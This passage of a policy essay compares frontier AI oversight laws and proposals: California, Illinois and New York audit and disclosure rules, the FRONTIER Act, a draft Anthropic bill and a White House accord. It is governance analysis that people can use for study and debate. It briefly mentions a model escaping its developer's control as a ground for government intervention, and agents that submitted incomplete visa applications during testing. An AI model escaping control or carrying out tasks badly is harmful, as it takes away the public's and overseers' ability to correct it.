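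CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) also preserves earlier versions of the bill, which gave developers a strong reason to seek certification. At first, a developer could have used the certificate as a defence against liability if its certified model injured someone. Legislators weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit that followed one of the law's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it.

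Removing the protection made capture less dangerous, because a developer would have gained a great deal from choosing a lenient verifier and using its certificate against victims. But the change also left developers with little reason to hire a verifier, since the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) says that nobody has to. Careless developers can skip verification, though careful ones might still want a good report to show a jury or a business customer.

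The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs. It must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups will bring in knowledge that the agency lacks, but the leading companies' own procedures could also become the standard, as Dickinson describes. Including rival companies may help if they distrust one another's methods. The law does not specify how many seats each side gets or how the groups settle disagreements.

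### Who sees the results

An honest report protects the public only if someone other than the developer reads it. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company it audited. Under SB 813, independent verification organizations must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and funding sources, but not on what they found at any company.

Illinois requires more disclosure. Within 30 days of receiving an audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, and send the copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. But the developer may first make any redactions it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Under the act, even officials who request the report are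 entitled only to a redacted copy.

Another clause exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through an investigation. The act would be stronger if the auditor sent the full report directly to the attorney general. Officials could then judge whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid an embarrassing result.

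The developer can also require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions make sense for details that could help someone steal a model. But they make it harder for the auditor to reconstruct its evidence if the developer later disputes a finding, and for a second team to repeat the work.

Employees may reveal problems that an audit misses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers in Illinois must let staff raise concerns anonymously and give them monthly updates on their reports. Staff who handle safety incidents can also use the attorney general's hotline. New York's law does not protect whistleblowers.

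### What a state can do after a bad report

In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce the frontier AI laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Private citizens cannot sue under them. Public-interest groups therefore lack the power that Ayres and Braithwaite most wanted them to have, which is to enforce the law when the attorney general will not.

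In New York, the attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services share the work of checking AI companies. The office can write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). An early version of the RAISE Act would have had a third party review each developer's safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It is unclear whether the office could restore that review through a rule. If it tried, developers would probably argue in court that legislators had already rejected the idea.

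AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* lists New York's maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, plus $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, $1 million is about ten minutes of revenue. Bad publicity might cost the developer more. The power to stop a release matters more than fines, because a fine cannot keep a dangerous model off the market. The main federal proposals would give that power to the Commerce Department.

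### Commerce's power under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the FRONTIER Act. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), an under secretary of commerce would license IVOs, and the very largest developers would have to retain one for continuing assessments. Developers would also report safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the same reports.

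Licensing would give the government more control over auditors than Illinois has, because a lenient IVO could lose its license. The developer would still choose its auditor from the licensed firms. The department would write the licensing rules later, and those rules would determine whether the system resembled Gujarat's old scheme or its reformed one. They could, for example, limit how much of an IVO's income comes from one client.

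Scott Franklin, another of the bill's sponsors, says it would cover only a "handful of companies" and leave start-ups alone. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that coverage would depend partly on how much a company invests in AI research. The bill could therefore cover a well-funded company with little revenue, which the Illinois audit rule does not cover.

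The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such an order could cover a model that the developer was still building or used only internally. This would give the secretary real power to stop a dangerous model, but the president can dismiss the secretary at any time.

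### Anthropic's draft and the federal judge

Anthropic has privately shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Under the bill, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours. Direct reporting improves on the Illinois law, under which an auditor's report reaches the state only through the developer. Baker Botts' account of the bill, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), does not specify who would choose and pay the evaluators.

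The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model.

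There is a good case for involving a judge. Federal judges serve for life, so after *Trump v. Slaughter* they are among the few officials who could decide such a case without fear of dismissal. The department would have to produce evidence, and the developer could respond to it. A president could not easily suspend a model to punish its developer or to please a rival company that had donated to his party. These dangers are plausible, because the department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Giving one department the power also addresses Gorsuch's worry about several agencies putting pressure on the same business.

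The same episode is a reason to be wary of Anthropic as the bill's author, because the draft would limit the power that the government had just used against the company. The draft would also leave the public dependent on one department. A developer that persuaded the commerce secretary not to go to court would have nothing to fear from other federal agencies, however strong the evaluators' evidence. That would make corrosive capture easy, and judges could not prevent it, because they decide only the cases that someone brings to them.

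Illinois also uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion that appear in Anthropic's draft, but to define the risks that developers must plan for and report on. Anthropic's draft uses them to determine when the government may intervene, which is a much more demanding use. The draft also lists fewer dangers, since the Illinois definition includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones.

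The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ most in what happens while the two sides argue. Under an emergency order, the model stops at once and the developer has to challenge the decision. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays in use until the judge acts, although judges can issue temporary orders within days or even hours. Stopping first is the better choice if

q × H > C,

where q is the chance that the department's warning is right, H is the damage to expect from each day of delay if it is right, and C is the daily cost of stopping the model. Suppose that a truly dangerous model has a 2% chance each day of causing $20 billion of damage, so that H is $400 million, and that stopping it costs $50 million a day. Stopping first is then worthwhile if more than one warning in eight is right.

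A conscientious department would probably do better than that, but one that issued warnings for political reasons might not. The choice between the two bills therefore depends largely on how much one trusts the commerce secretary. Congress could make that trust matter less by allowing emergency orders that lapse after, say, seven days unless a judge extends them. It could also let state attorneys general go to the same judge if the department refused to.

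### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) summarises the four commitments in the one-page accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. Each company will have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive reports from the team and the auditor.

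The commitments leave open who chooses and pays the auditor, how long it serves and what would make it independent. If a company decided all of this itself, the accord would add little to the arrangement most large companies already have with their accountants. The board committee could protect an auditor from managers who wanted a favourable report. But its members would still be directors of the company, and none of the four commitments requires them to report their findings to the government or the public.

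The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they would write the rules that their own auditors apply. No supervisor would approve those rules, whereas one would under Thomas's plan. Private plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination on the pace of development. The accord mentions turning the commitments into law, but only "over time".

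The industry has been more supportive of this accord than of most of the state laws. Anthropic signed it and had earlier supported SB 53, but technology companies lobbied against the RAISE Act. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group for software companies, wrote to legislators in August 2025 to oppose an earlier version of AB 1405. Its opposition does not show that it caused the later changes to the bill.

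Federal policy could become stricter after the Super Intelligence Force reports on the risks and opportunities of AI. Trump gave it 120 days from 4 October, so the report is due on 1 February 2027. The force is supposed to coordinate policy across the government and recommend how to oversee AI, but it cannot make its recommendations binding. Its head, Jay Clayton, said in October that people want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", MeriTalk (2026) reported. He was considering compulsory incident reports, and gave the example of Anthropic agents that had submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. The government would learn about accidents from such reports, but requiring them would not settle who audits the companies before an accident happens.

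### Whether federal law should replace state law

A federal law could strengthen these checks or remove some of them, depending on how it treated state laws. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors presented it as a uniform national standard that would avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, which is the subject of the Illinois audit rule. A developer would then have one overseer to win over instead of several.

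In November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws that were less strict. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would also expand incident reporting. It would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Federal law would set a minimum, as it would under Jayapal's framework, so Illinois could keep its audits or tighten them. But developers might have to satisfy several different sets of rules, and courts would have to decide which of two differently worded rules was stricter.

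The Illinois law already lets the state accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own rules, so developers could avoid doing the same work twice. The federal law must be at least roughly as strict and must also require independent audits. This compromise works only if Congress leaves the state law in force.

### What the new Congress can change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat.

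These numbers make Obernolte's position important. He had not agreed to Trahan's changes by the end of November, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. She doesn't need his vote in the House, but without its leading Republican sponsor the bill would have more trouble in the Senate and at the White House. The original bill will lapse when the old Congress ends in January, so someone will have to introduce a new version either way. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a caucus on AI safety, which could supply some Republican votes but far too few to override a veto.

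Democrats can do more by blocking any federal law that would override the state laws. Such a law couldn't pass without their votes, so they can protect the Illinois audits for at least two years. Trump could still challenge the state laws in court, as he threatened in his December 2025 order.

The new majorities can also investigate without Trump's consent. A committee could subpoena the companies' audit contracts under the accord and find out who chose each auditor, how much the auditor was paid and whether the company had changed the auditor's report. It could ask the Commerce Department for any model warnings that officials had decided not to pursue. The Senate could question nominees for the department about those decisions and reject those who gave poor answers.

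State governments may act sooner than Congress. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. Any of these states could copy the Illinois audit rule and add the safeguards it lacks, such as having the state assign the auditor and sending the full report directly to the attorney general.
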